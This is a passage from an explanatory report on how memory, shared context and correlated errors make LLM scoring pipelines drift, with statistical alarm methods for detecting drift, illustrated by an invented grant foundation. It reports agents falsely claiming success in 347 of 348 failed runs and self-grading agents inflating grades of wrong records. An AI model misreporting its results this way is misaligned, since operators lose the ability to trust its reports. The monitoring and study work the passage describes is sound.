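| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
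|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse selection | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. Strict selection was best for all three, but a funder could not apply it to every application, because the correct answers are known only years later, if ever. The coarse rule is more realistic. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver below its fixed-memory result.

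Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behaviour experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output. This correlation does not prove copying, since similar tasks often deserve similar answers. A comparison with error-free memory provides stronger evidence. For AgentDriver, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent performed worse with its own records from the start. The gap widened over time under the add-all and coarse rules, but closed after roughly 2,000 tasks under strict selection.

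### Lessons that bring back old errors

Many agents also store lessons, which are general rules that a model writes from past cases. Suppose the foundation's model writes that hydrology proposals usually overstate their sample sizes. It then scores hydrology proposals lower, and those scores go into the store. An engineer deletes the lesson, but the many low scores remain, so the model writes the same lesson again the next time it summarizes the records.

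Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tested three models on household tasks in a text-based world, purchases in a simulated shop and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. They then froze the memory, so that testing added no records, and measured success on separate tasks.

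Agents succeeded on 53.5% of tasks when they stored raw records, 49.0% when they stored lessons and 49.3% when they stored both, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task. The best design reached 59.9% by storing raw records, writing temporary guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarding the guidance afterwards.

A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent kept its guidance. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding the guidance raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. The gains were smaller with Qwen3-Coder-Next, from 92.7% to 96.0% on household tasks and from 47.3% to 54.0% on shopping.

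These gains don't prove that old errors reappeared in new lessons. To look for such errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons written from records of tasks that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly when a task is hard.

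Rewriting can damage lessons even when the underlying records are correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. After the model repeatedly rewrote its lessons from those solutions, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. Testing only puzzles it had already solved exaggerates the fall, since some of the first successes were probably lucky. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs avoids much of this bias. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of rewriting and 38.5% after ten passes.

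Chance outcomes can also produce bad lessons. In Nakayashiki (2026), *Lessons from Luck*, a model read about an agent that chose the more reliable of two tools but failed by bad luck. The model then wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases when shown that lesson, compared with 0.4% when shown an irrelevant note. Both sessions could see the full record of the tools' reliability. The effect was clear in six of 11 models. In research funding, good choices often fail by bad luck too, so a lesson written from one failed project could count unfairly against the next.

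### Records that have gone out of date

A correct record can become misleading when the rules change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simple calendar, task list and mail service. Six models each completed a task, and then a similar one after the service had changed without notice. For example, the calendar renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". It still accepted requests that used the old name but saved the event without participants.

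| Documentation | No experience | Up-to-date experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% to 100% | 100% | 26% to 49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience helped agents while it was correct, but after the change, agents with experience did worse than agents without it. Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Many copied the old field name even when the tool definition they had been given contained the new one. When the documentation was complete, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

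Having more earlier tasks in the conversation lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Memory files, retrieved notes and saved scripts also caused failures, though fewer than a full conversation did.

The foundation would face a similar risk if it changed its rubric so that a score of 7 required a data-sharing plan. Thousands of old records would still show 7s for proposals without one. The failure rates for scoring applications may be very different from those for filling in calendar requests, but the operator should test the new rubric with the old records in memory.

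Such a test should use records that the pipeline wrote itself. Researchers often write an agent's history by hand, and Xu and colleagues found that this can hide most of the problem. When their hand-written history included a step that checked the saved result, agents copied the check along with the outdated request, and 88% succeeded after the change. Without that step, 58% succeeded. Only 46% succeeded when they had done the earlier task themselves. Compared with up-to-date experience, the hand-written history with the check lowered the success rate by only about a fifth as much as the agents' own experience did.

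### Biases that did not spread

Memory does not pass on every bias. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each question and stored the one that a biased evaluator preferred. A second agent then retrieved the stored answers while working on new questions. Liu measured the Wasserstein distance between the second agent's scores when it used the biased store and its scores when it used a clean one.

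When the evaluator favoured long answers, the distance was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) for an older DeepSeek model. It was 0 for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. An evaluator that favoured appeals to authority produced a distance of 11.45 in one early run, but all 15 controlled repeats gave 0.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a bias will spread, but the zeros should be interpreted with some caution. Two stores with different texts would normally lead to slightly different answers. An exact zero may mean that the biased and clean evaluators chose much the same answers, leaving little bias to pass on. In some of the authority tests, all the candidate answers did score similarly. Memory can also still affect newer models, as it did in the puzzle-solving and outdated-tool experiments, which used models from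 2026.

### Evidence from longer runs

No published study seems to follow a deployed decision pipeline for months and compare it with a copy that has no memory. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) comes closest in duration. It reports on agent memory over months of work on one software project, where agents remembered a plan but lost the reasons for it, or proposed work that already existed. These are useful warnings, but a coding project has no stream of comparable scores in which to measure drift.

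*LiveMACE* (2026) compared trading agents with and without memory in changing markets. Memory lowered Gemini's return by 1.32 percentage points over the whole period but raised it by 0.53 points in the later part. It lowered GPT's return by 1.46 points over the whole period and 1.80 points in the later part. GPT's memory contained a single entry throughout, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between periods can arise without records accumulating.

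Changes in the inputs can also look like an effect of memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an email agent whose behaviour changed over time because the incoming emails changed. In a grant pipeline, the applicants change while the memory store grows, so a trend in the scores alone cannot show that memory caused it. To separate the two, the operator needs to run the same applications with and without the stored records.

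### Choosing what to store and what to delete

The λ model suggests a simple way to weaken the loop. If the model reads only scores that people have checked, and those scores are unbiased, a bias b in new scores cannot feed back into the records. It stays at b instead of growing to b/(1 − λ). If a share h of the records that the model reads are human-checked, the final bias is

b / [1 − λ(1 − h)]

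With λ = 0.8 and b = 0.2, checking half the records would reduce the final bias from 1.0 to 0.33. The scores would still vary less than they would without memory, because the model would still give weight to the records' average.

Checking records early helps. Chen and colleagues added a fixed number of verified answers to their stores at different times. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% when they added the answers at the beginning, 33% when they spread them evenly throughout and 40% when they added them at the end, compared with 47% when they added none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a repeat with 220. For the foundation, this favours having people review most of the first few weeks' scores over spreading the same effort across a year.

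Automatic checks take less effort but can make matters worse. Chen and colleagues also tried admitting a record only if it agreed with the majority. Because most of the records were already false, the check rejected corrections, and the stores ended up 99.3% false. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that grade their own work: they can give wrong records inflated grades, which makes them more likely to reuse those records.

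The effect of deleting records also depends on the quality of the check. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that agents had retrieved several times with poor results. The CIC-IoT agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged the results against correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. Deleting rarely retrieved records was safer. It reduced AgentDriver's strictly selected store from 1,178 records to 467 without changing the agent's success rate.

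A pipeline can delete records after a fixed period without judging their quality. If the foundation's model averaged only the last 30 days of scores, the influence of an old error would eventually shrink by about 87% every 30 days at λ = 0.3, and by about 35% at λ = 0.8. If the store keeps every record, each further reduction of the same percentage takes longer than the one before. But expiry also removes old records that are still useful, such as records of rare types of application.

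Storing raw records is a sensible default because the operator can write new lessons from them, but cannot recover omitted details from a lesson. Zhang and colleagues found that agents using raw records were competitive with those using lessons in several tests. Raw records still contain old errors, so they need checking and expiry dates too.

If a pipeline does need lessons, better instructions can reduce the harm. Nakayashiki asked the model to judge whether a decision had been sound given what was known before its outcome. This lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered the rate to 3.1%.

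After a rule change, the position of a warning can matter more than its wording. Xu and colleagues found that telling agents to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction was next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. Even next to the request, the instruction led to only 25% success when the documentation lacked the answer. Asking agents to check the saved result led to 91% success when the documentation had the answer and 69% when it didn't, but required more than twice as many model calls. Grant scores can't be checked for mistakes this way, so the foundation would do better to put the current rubric beside each application and remove scores made under the old one.

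### Feedback loops in policing and in law

Feedback loops were a concern before language models had memories. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the software keeps sending them to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it. Changing how the software used the crimes that officers discovered did prevent it.

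Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses the same problem in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

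The list of high-risk uses does not mention research grants, so the invented foundation might fall outside the rule. A lender with a similar pipeline would probably count as high-risk, but it could still dispute whether a fixed model with a growing memory store "continues to learn". The λ model gives a practical reason to treat the pipeline as if it does continue to learn, because past outputs can change future scores even when the weights stay the same.

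## How agents that share context come to agree

A pipeline can have several agents score the same application and average the results, so that their errors partly cancel. The foundation, for example, might average five agents' scores instead of using one. Averaging helps less when the agents make the same mistakes, which they may do because they read each other's answers, read the same retrieved records, or learned the same tendencies in training.

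### The effective number of agents

Suppose each agent's score differs from the score an application deserves by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the agents' errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n. At ρ = 0.6, the average of five agents has a variance of 0.68σ², the same as the average of about 1.5 independent agents. In general, averaging n agents reduces variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.6 a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

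The difference matters near the cut-off. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of one point, a single agent wrongly funds an application that deserves 6.5 about 31% of the time. The rate falls to 13% for five independent agents, but only to 27% for five agents with ρ = 0.6.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not scores. Good agents' scores should be correlated, because some applications are better than others.

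*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlation among nine models from seven families. Without seeing each other's answers, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They did this for 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

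A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each of its members. Error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

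The effective number also depends on what the panel is estimating. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when they counted right and wrong answers. When they measured how closely the panel matched the proportions of people choosing each label, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels. They also raised the accuracy of small panels by 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes, so the five most accurate models may not make the best panel of five.

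### What changes when agents read each other

Suppose five agents with independent errors of variance 1 compare their scores, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. The gaps between their scores halve, but the average does not change, so its error variance is still 0.2.

If the other four agents instead move halfway towards the first agent to speak, the gaps halve as before, but the first agent's error has a weight of 60% in the average, and the error variance doubles to 0.4. The panel is then as accurate as 2.5 independent agents instead of five.

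The first agent may also have noticed an impossible sample size in the proposal, in which case following that agent makes everyone more accurate. Disagreement would fall just as it does in the other two cases, so rising agreement alone is not enough to distinguish learning from conformity.

### Experiments with open-ended text

The longest experiments on agents that read each other's messages concern conversation, not decisions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They ran this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents could see recent dialogue and retrieve older messages from a long-term memory.

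The researchers measured meaning by converting each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured how far each block was from the first block of the same run, and how far apart separate runs were at the same point.

They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of n texts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing every entry by n gives a table whose eigenvalues λ, which describe how the texts group together, add up to 1. The score is

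Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Three identical texts score 1, and three unrelated texts score 3. If two are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.9.

The agents kept using new words, but their conversations stayed close in meaning to where they had begun. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.19, where 0 means the same direction in the embedding. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, human discussions on Reddit moved 0.14 further from their starting points than the models' did. The Vendi score, which is better evidence of narrowing than distance from the start, fell by only 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. "Collapse" is therefore a strong word for the change over time. The narrow range of meaning the conversations covered overall is more striking.

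Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, such as different prompts, more agents and mixed models, and none reliably produced a wider range of coherent meanings. In one test, they removed the long-term memory from a GPT-4-mini group for three runs of 200 rounds. The agents used more varied words, but the range of meaning within a run did not increase, and separate runs became more alike. Shared memory therefore can't be the only cause of the agreement. The test was small, and it did not remove all the shared context because the agents could still see recent dialogue.

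Other results suggest causes beyond the exchange between agents. A single model that read only its own earlier output levelled off in much the same way. Separate runs of the same model resembled each other even though they shared no dialogue, as one would expect if the similarity came from training. Kohli's judges also had correlated errors without any contact.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the foundation's work, though from the applicant's side. Groups of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals, 50 on each of 20 topics, and the study covered more than 10,000 in all. When five experts compared sets of proposals, the Vendi score matched their judgment of which was more diverse 87% of the time.

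Groups of agents playing early-career researchers had a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The agents read each other's work in both settings, so the difference came from their roles. A model rated the less diverse proposals higher in quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Increasing the group from three agents to seven lowered the Vendi score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's started with the most diverse ideas.

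Chen and colleagues caution that these findings may not carry over to other tasks. Scoring is especially different because fifty proposals on a topic should vary, while five agents that score the same proposal should agree if the evidence is clear.

### Experiments with decisions

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, ICML 2026) tested two kinds of decision. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether an answer from GPT-3.5 or one from GPT-4 was better. The agents first decided alone, then read each other's responses and could revise their own, for seven rounds in total.

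At low sampling temperatures, modest initial biases grew into a consensus within one or two rounds of exchange. The investment agents converged on US stocks, and the GPT-3.5 judges converged on answers written by GPT-3.5. The investment agents earned worse returns than at higher temperatures, and the judges agreed less with human judgments. Some of this agreement would have occurred without any exchange, because identical models with little randomness tend to give the same first answer. But the bias grew after the first round, which is evidence that reading each other's responses also had an effect.

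Okawa explains the growth with a model from the physics of magnets. For a choice between two options, let m be the average vote, from −1 if every agent picks one option to +1 if every agent picks the other. Leaving out random variation, the next round's average is

m_next = tanh[(λzm + b) / T]

Here λ is each agent's tendency to conform, z is the number of others it reads, b is its own leaning, and T is the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. The critical quantity is λz/T. When it is above about 1, a slight leaning can spread to most of the group, although the change is more gradual in small groups than in large ones. For example, if b/T is 0.1, 55% of agents favour an option before any discussion. With λz/T at 0.5, that share settles at about 60%. With λz/T at 2, it rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds.

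Based on Okawa's model, raising the temperature, letting each agent read fewer others, or mixing different kinds of agents may weaken consensus. In a test with three agents, mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models reached a weaker consensus than groups of identical models. For a funder, mixing models seems preferable to raising the temperature, which also adds noise to every score.

Agreement can grow quickly even among different models. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models chose short thematic labels for online comments. They estimated the labels' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It fell from 7.66 to 0.42 with five models, most steeply after the first exchange, but hardly changed with two (13.55 to 13.11). Because the calculation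 pools every model's labels, the dimension can fall when models agree on a label for each comment, even if different comments still get different labels.

Agreement can make labels better or worse, as two of the discussions show. In one, the agents replaced several similar labels with "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which was clearer and kept their common meaning. In the other, they replaced distinct labels such as "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture" with one vague label about compassion fatigue. The overlap in wording rose sharply in both discussions.

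In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) tried to isolate the effect of messages from other agents. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly assigned probabilities to five categories of gender stereotyping. From the fifth of ten rounds, each agent's prompt included its own previous answer and the average of the others' answers. Liu measured how much each agent's answer shifted between rounds, divided by the shift among isolated agents. This ratio was 0.803 with the messages, 0.978 without them and 1.082 when irrelevant text replaced the other agents' answers.

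The agents became steadier, but this is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems because the measure compares each agent's answer with its own earlier answer, not with other agents' answers. Reminding an agent of its earlier answer could explain some of the effect. With three agents, the ratio was 1.14, so the effect may reverse in small groups. The agents also had no specific text to judge, unlike a model reading a grant application.

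In a smaller test of ten runs, the effect disappeared as soon as the other agents' answers were no longer in the prompt. If this holds for scoring, the foundation could stop the influence by hiding the other agents' scores. It would also have to hide them in the memory store, since retrieved records could bring them back into the prompt.

The rates of convergence in these experiments are not a good guide to the foundation's, because the experiments differ too much from a scoring pipeline. Correlated errors are the finding most likely to carry over, because they appeared in ordinary classification tasks without discussion between agents. Conformity, like the influence of earlier verdicts, is probably strongest for close calls.

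### What to log

For every application, the pipeline should save each agent's score and verdict twice, once before the agent reads the other agents' output and once after, along with what it read and in what order. Before giving its first score, an agent must not see any shared conversation or retrieved record that contains another agent's score for the same application.

With these logs, an operator can use cases with known answers to check whether discussion helps. In the following invented example, five agents each judge 100 such cases, for a total of 500 verdicts.

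| | Discussion A | Discussion B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous cases before reading | 40 | 40 |
| Unanimous cases after reading | 80 | 80 |
| Verdicts changed from wrong to right | 60 | 35 |
| Verdicts changed from right to wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Correct verdicts before reading | 350 | 350 |
| Correct verdicts after reading | 400 | 350 |

Agreement rose equally in both discussions, but only the agents in discussion A became more accurate. Even discussion A may have been unnecessary, because if the agents only moved towards the majority, a vote on their first verdicts would have given the same decisions. The operator should therefore compare the final decision with the majority or average of the blind answers.

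The operator can also use these cases to estimate ρ, by computing the correlation between each pair of agents' errors and averaging the results. With 100 cases, a correlation of 0.6 between one pair's scoring errors has a standard error of about 0.06. Noise in the human scores is a larger problem, because every agent's error includes the same human mistake. If the agents' own errors are independent and the human scores are as noisy as the agents', the measured correlation will be 0.5, and five independent agents will appear equivalent to only 1.7. Kohli largely avoided this by using 100 labels per item. A foundation with two reviewers per application could not do this, so it should treat its estimate of ρ as an upper limit.

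Most applications have no known answer, but the operator can still use their logs to investigate why agreement is rising. If agreement rises only after the agents read each other's answers, the operator should look at how they exchange them. If it also rises among the blind scores, which the agents give before reading each other's answers, the cause must be something else, such as the models, the applications or the retrieved records. Giving each agent a different set of records for a sample of applications would show whether the records are responsible.

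## Alarms that watch a stream continuously

A test designed for a single comparison raises too many false alarms when an operator repeats it every day. Suppose the operator tests each day's scores at the 5% level and nothing ever changes. Over 100 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Testing at the 0.05% level would bring that down to about 5%, but the operator would have to decide in advance to stop after 100 days, and most pipelines have no planned end.

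Retesting data as it accumulates has the same fault. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a psychology study of "power posing" whose researchers tested about 25 people, then 10, 7 and 5 more, and checked the effect along the way. The study's lead author later disavowed its conclusion. Anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary test in this way will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect.

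Rules designed for continuous use have two main measures of performance. The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

### Four alarm rules

Three of the rules below use the foundation's daily mean score, x. In the reference period, x had an average μ of 6.2 and a standard deviation σ of 0.127. Each day the software computes z = (x − μ)/σ, the distance of x from μ in standard deviations.

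The Shewhart chart uses one day at a time:

Alarm if |zₜ| > 3

For the foundation, this means a daily mean below 5.82 or above 6.58.

The exponentially weighted moving average also uses earlier days, but gives them less and less weight. Starting from e₀ = 0,

eₜ = w zₜ + (1 − w) eₜ₋₁

Alarm if |eₜ| > L √(w / (2 − w))

With w = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.98, or slightly less during the first days. A larger w makes the rule behave more like a Shewhart chart.

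CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It keeps one running sum for rises and another for falls, both starting at 0:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Dₜ = max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

Alarm if Uₜ > h or Dₜ > h

Subtracting k each day pulls both sums back towards zero while nothing has changed. Operators usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same average run length.

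ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no old average. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It works on individual scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Add the new score to a window of past scores.
2. For every way of splitting the window into n₀ older and n₁ newer scores, compare the two means.
3. If any two means differ by more than the threshold, sound the alarm and delete the older scores.

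The threshold is

√[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

where n is the total number of scores in the window. If the mean has not changed, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. These small chances can add up over a long stream.

ADWIN's simplest threshold is very conservative. With δ = 0.05, 6,000 old scores and 1,000 new ones, the means would have to differ by 0.88 points on the foundation's scale to trigger an alarm. The threshold would stay above 0.37 points however many new scores arrived, so a rise of 0.3 would very probably go unnoticed. A version that uses the observed variance of the scores is more sensitive. With either version, the newer scores become the standard after an alarm, so the operator should keep the scores from the original reference period.

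### CUSUM on ten days of scores

In this invented example, the foundation's true mean rises from 6.2 to 6.4 after day 4, which would add about eight grants a day. CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Mean score | z | Upper sum U | Lower sum D | Moving average e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.11 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 6.29 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 6.16 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
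| 4 | 6.24 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 6.37 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 6.31 | 0.87 | 2.52 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 6.47 | 2.13 | 4.15 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 6.40 | 1.57 | 5.22 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 6.42 | 1.73 | 6.45 | 0 | 1.20 |

On day 6, for example, the upper sum is 0.84 + 1.81 − 0.5 = 2.15. It passes 5 on day 9, the fifth day after the change, and the moving average passes its limit on the same day. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm in the ten days, because no daily mean reaches 6.58.

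CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. The upper sum was last zero on day 4, so the rise probably began around day 5. The daily means since then average 6.40, which is an estimate of the new level.

### Why accumulation finds small shifts sooner

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the rules for independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean and standard deviation. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm. Every alarm in the row for no shift is false.

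| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Moving average (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A shift of one standard deviation in the foundation's daily means is only 0.13 points. CUSUM would detect it in about 10 days, compared with about 44 for the Shewhart chart, and would also give fewer false alarms.

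The Shewhart chart is slow because it uses only the current day's value. After a rise of one standard deviation, each day has a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, no matter how many slightly high days came before it. With CUSUM, each day after the rise adds 0.5 to the upper sum on average, so the sum reaches 5 in about ten days. Adding up the days helps because the total effect of the shift over n days grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the total grows only as √n.

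A single day's data can reveal a large jump, so the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. Operators often run both charts. Adding warning patterns to a Shewhart chart, such as several points in a row on one side of the centre line, speeds up detection but greatly shortens the average run length.

After repairing a pipeline, the operator may want a more sensitive alarm in case the repair failed. Starting both CUSUM sums at 2.5 instead of 0 cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 observations. When there is no shift, the average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 observations.

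### Monitoring spread and dependence

The same rules can detect variance collapse if the operator applies them to the average of the squared deviations (s − 6.2)² over each day's 200 scores. If nothing has changed, this average has a mean of 3.24 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the operator can standardize it and feed it into CUSUM.

If the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1.8 to 1.7, the expected squared deviation falls from 3.24 to 2.89, a drop of about 1.1 of its own standard deviations. CUSUM would detect this in about nine days, while a three-standard-error chart of the daily standard deviation would take about 44.

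A shift in level also raises the squared deviations, so the operator should read the two charts together. The textbook chapter's example charts the diameters of 15 holes in surgical tables. The sum for spread crossed its limit at the tenth hole but fell back below it at the twelfth. The sum for level crossed its limit at the ninth and stayed above it, which pointed to a change in the mean.

To monitor run variance, the foundation could score 50 of each day's applications a second time. Half the squared difference between an application's two scores equals, on average, the run variance, which is normally 0.36. The mean of this quantity over 50 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.072, so a rise in the run standard deviation from 0.60 to 0.66 would raise the mean by about that amount. For yes/no verdicts, the operator can use the share of pairs that disagree instead.

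Detecting dependence on earlier decisions requires a third number, the product of each score's deviation from 6.2 and the previous score's deviation, divided by 3.24. If scores are independent, the daily average of this number is about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A correlation of 0.3 between consecutive scores would move the average by more than four standard deviations, so either chart would probably detect it within two days.

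### Evidence as a betting account

The run lengths in the textbook chapter depend on the scores being normally distributed. An e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence against "no change", avoids this assumption. An operator can check it at every step without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit.

One way to build an e-process is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the mean score has changed. If the mean is still 6.2, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

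Let yₜ be a score divided by 10, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let θ be the old mean on the same scale, 0.62. After each score, the gambler's wealth becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × [1 + λ(yₜ − θ)]

The gambler must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the score. λ is positive for a bet on a rise and negative for a bet on a fall. Keeping λ between −1/(1 − θ) and 1/θ, here −2.6 and 1.6, prevents the wealth from falling below zero. If the expected score is still 0.62, the expected value of the bracket is 1. The following example uses λ = 1.

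| Score | yₜ − θ | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5.1 | −0.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 8.6 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 6.9 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 7.8 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.53 |

A wealth of 1.53 is very weak evidence. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, gives the level that would justify an alarm. If nothing has changed, then for any α between 0 and 1,

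P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time) ≤ α

To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the operator sounds the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. This limit covers the whole life of the pipeline, however often the operator checks. If the foundation's scores rose by 0.3 points on the day the betting began, the wealth would reach 20 after roughly 220 scores, or a little over a day.

At the maximum bet, λ = 1/0.62, a single score of 0 would reduce the wealth to zero, and no later evidence could restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. To watch for both rises and falls, the operator can put half the starting wealth on each, because the average of two e-processes is also an e-process.

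### Finding a change that comes late

A single account is slow to detect a change that comes late. While nothing changes, a gambler with λ = 1 typically loses about 1.7% of the money per score and has about 3% of it left after one day. If the scores rose by 0.3 points after 30 days, the account would need about 39 more days to recover its losses and reach 20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by opening a new account with 1 unit at every step. One of these accounts always begins just after the change, so it has no earlier losses to recover. If all the accounts place the same bets, the software needs to store only their total:

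Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × [1 + λ(yₜ − θ)]

For the five scores above, the running total is 1.12, 1.89, 3.58, 4.90 and 6.84. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level A.

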